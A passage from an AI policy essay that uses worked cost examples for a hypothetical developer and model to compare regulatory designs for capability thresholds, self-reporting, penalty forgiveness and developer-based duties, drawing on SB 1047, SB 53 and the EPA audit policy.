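A rule can also require reports long before it requires safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that technical staff must report and those that would pause development. Staff would also report on a regular schedule, and whenever the project increased its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) by a set amount. With several triggers for reporting, a danger that one misses might show up through another.

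Suppose Alder has to report any biology score above 35, while the expensive duties still begin at 60. Its model Heron scores 41 even on a low-effort test, so Alder has to report it. The regulator then knows that Heron exists and can ask how Alder ran the test. To stay below 35, Alder would have to weaken the test further, which would be harder to justify.

Reporting is cheap only if it doesn't predictably lead to something expensive. If half of all reports led to an investigation that ended in $50 million of duties, reporting would cost Alder $25 million on average, and the notch would in effect move down to 35. Hastings-Woodhouse was writing about a project run by the US government. Its staff could report a problem to their superiors without losing sales, but a private developer could not.

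Nobody knows how wide the buffer should be, as Anthropic found with its first policy. If the threshold is too low, then once every new model crosses it, the regulator can no longer tell from the reports which models need attention, unless the reports include enough detail to rank them.

### Treating an untested model as dangerous

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a developer has a reason to test if the rule presumes that an untested model is above the threshold. An early draft of SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, worked roughly this way. According to the California Legislature's summary, the draft required the developer of a covered model to be able to shut it down fully, among other duties, until the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, the developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities with a margin for safety and for later modifications.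 The draft also required developers without an exemption to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

Raman and colleagues recommend a similar "affirmative safety" approach, in which the developer has to show that its model is safe enough. Drug companies likewise can't sell a new medicine until they have shown that it is safe and effective. But the comparison is imperfect because frontier AI changes much faster than drug development. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, which gives a regulator time to learn what good evidence looks like.

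The main objection to the presumption is that it makes developers of harmless models pay for tests or safeguards they don't need. A legislator can limit this by applying the presumption only above a certain amount of compute, as the EU does, but it then wouldn't cover small but capable models. The presumption also rewards developers for using weak tests, as the earlier example showed.

### Separating the report from the duty

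Alder would have less to fear from an honest report if a worse score didn't automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, are due on a schedule whatever the company finds. A law could similarly require a full account of Heron's abilities every quarter and leave decisions about safeguards to a separate process.

Confidentiality further reduces the downside of honest reporting. California exempts risk assessments, incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports from public-records requests, according to LexBlog.

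Kolt and colleagues would add a reward by sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. For example, if Birch discovers that a certain trick gets past a common biology filter, Alder learns about it only if Alder also reports.

Sharing reports only with companies that contribute their own is attractive, but a company could contribute something trivial to get access to everyone else's, so someone would have to judge what counts as a contribution. The companies with the most to report might also have the least to learn from the others.

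Separating reports from duties has a more basic difficulty. If Alder reports 63 and nothing follows, the regulator is better informed but Heron is no safer. If the regulator does act, other developers will notice that a frank report led to expensive duties, and the separation will not exist in practice. Separation probably works best for information that regulators want for writing better rules later, and worst for a model that needs safeguards this month.

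### Forgiving companies that report themselves

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. Under the 2000 version of its audit policy, a company generally has to disclose a violation within 21 days of discovery and correct it within 60 days. If the company meets all the policy's conditions, the agency drops the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. If it meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit, the agency cuts that part by 75%. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

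Studies of this EPA policy are the best evidence on self-reporting, though none concerns AI. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance. The findings of *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) were less encouraging. Self-reported violations were typically minor compared with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and were often paperwork failures.

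A penalty waiver for AI developers might therefore lead companies to admit to many late documents but few missed capabilities. It would also depend on strong enforcement, because a waiver matters only if the company expects to pay the penalty.

Suppose Alder released Heron after a weak test and later discovers that the true score is 63. If Alder stays silent, there is a 50% chance that someone finds out, in which case it must pay a $60 million fine and $50 million for the safeguards, so silence costs $55 million on average.

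| If Alder reports the mistake | Cost (millions of dollars) | Does reporting beat silence? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays the full fine | 110 | No |
| The regulator cuts the fine by 75% | 65 | No |
| The regulator waives the fine | 50 | Yes |

With California's maximum fine of $1 million, staying silent would cost Alder only $25.5 million on average, and even a complete waiver wouldn't persuade it to report.

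Forgiveness can also be abused. Alder could deliberately run a weak test, sell without safeguards for several months, and then confess. The EPA's right to recover the savings is meant to prevent this kind of abuse. A regulator applying a similar clause to AI would have to estimate the value of an early launch, which is much harder than pricing a pollution filter that a factory didn't buy.

### Regulating the developer

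Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the problem by attaching duties to large developers, whatever their models can do. A covered company would regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. Heron's monthly updates, each too small to count as a new model, would no longer escape reporting, because the duty to report would not depend on whether a model was new.

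This approach also covers dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. For instance, a company might let a rival state steal a powerful training method, or might combine a very capable agent with a weaker model that knows a lot about pathogens. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks and insurers, which US law often regulates as institutions because their products change quickly. The comparison supports the legal design, but it isn't evidence that banks report their problems more honestly than drug companies do.

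A company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers an attempt would be obvious. The French case suggests, however, that even a simple measure of size needs someone to check it.

They take more seriously the objection that a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many dangerous models if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer. They also accept that a capability trigger might be reasonable for a model that clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, if lawmakers draft it cautiously.

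SB 53 is a compromise, with thresholds for both compute and revenue. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the state reviews the law's definitions every year partly because more models could pass the compute threshold as computing improves and investment grows, which could extend the law to companies that legislators didn't have in mind.

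The Center for Data Innovation instead wants Congress to have the federal centre that tests AI models develop a dynamic definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. Such a definition would track the danger more closely than revenue does. But if it relied on companies' own tests, companies would again have an incentive not to look for those capabilities.

Size or spending is a better basis than capability for deciding who has to test and report, because a developer can't change either by testing less. The safeguards a model needs still have to depend on its capability.

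### The same rules for competitors

Part of the cost of honest reporting is the business a developer loses to less careful rivals. Suppose $20 million of Alder's $50 million cost is for safeguards, and the other $30 million is sales that go to Birch while Heron is delayed. If Birch has a similar model and must meet the same duties, Alder might lose only $10 million in sales, and its total cost would fall to $30 million. Under the earlier formula, Alder would then report a score of 63 only if hiding it would cost more than $19 million in lost reputation, down from $59 million.

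One way to bind all frontier developers is through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal powers. Lawfare describes a proposal for AI that the US executive branch was considering. The body's rules would have the force of law for all of these developers, and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would stifle development. Lawfare's answer is to design the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency carefully. Capture is a specific danger for capability thresholds because the members could set each threshold just above what their own best models can do.

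Applying the same rules to every developer also doesn't guarantee that they will all report honestly. If Alder tests Heron thoroughly and Birch tests an equally capable model for an afternoon, both companies are under the same threshold but only Alder bears the burden. The rules therefore have to require a common test, run to a common standard. Even then, the rules won't reach foreign developers outside the law's jurisdiction, which may still compete for the same customers.

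### Heron under three designs

Suppose Alder's staff are almost certain that a good test would give Heron a score of 63, just above the threshold of 60. A good test costs $5 million, and a weak one, which would give a score of 41, costs $1 million. The duties cost $50 million. For simplicity, the table leaves out reputation and the benefit of announcing a strong model.

In the first design, the duties begin only if a model scores above 60 on a test. In the second, they apply unless it scores below 60 on a test that Alder chooses. In the third, the law requires Alder to test Heron in a specified way, with search tools, several attempts and no refusals. Outside evaluators then recheck models and catch half of the weak tests. If the regulator finds that a company skipped the test or ran a weak one, the company pays a $60 million fine as well as the cost of the duties. The regulator always notices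 a missing test.

| Alder's choice (average cost in millions of dollars) | Duties follow a high score | Untested models count as above the line | Compulsory test with rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 50 | 110 |
| Weak test, report 41 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Good test, report 63 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Best reply | Don't test | Run a weak test | Run a good test |

The presumption leads Alder to test, but only with a weak test. If the regulator rejected weak tests under the second design, Alder's cheapest choice would be a precautionary classification, which involves safeguards but no test and would cost $50 million.

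Under the third design, honesty is Alder's cheapest option by only $1 million. If the maximum fine were $1 million instead of $60 million, the weak test would cost $26.5 million on average and Alder would go back to it. Applying the same duties to Birch widens the gap. If that lowers the cost of Alder's duties to $30 million, a good test and an honest report cost $35 million, compared with $46 million for the weak test. Honesty is then still cheaper if the evaluators catch only 40% of weak tests, but not if they catch 30%. Even this design therefore fails if the evaluators catch too few weak tests because they get only three days and a version of Heron that refuses most of the questions.
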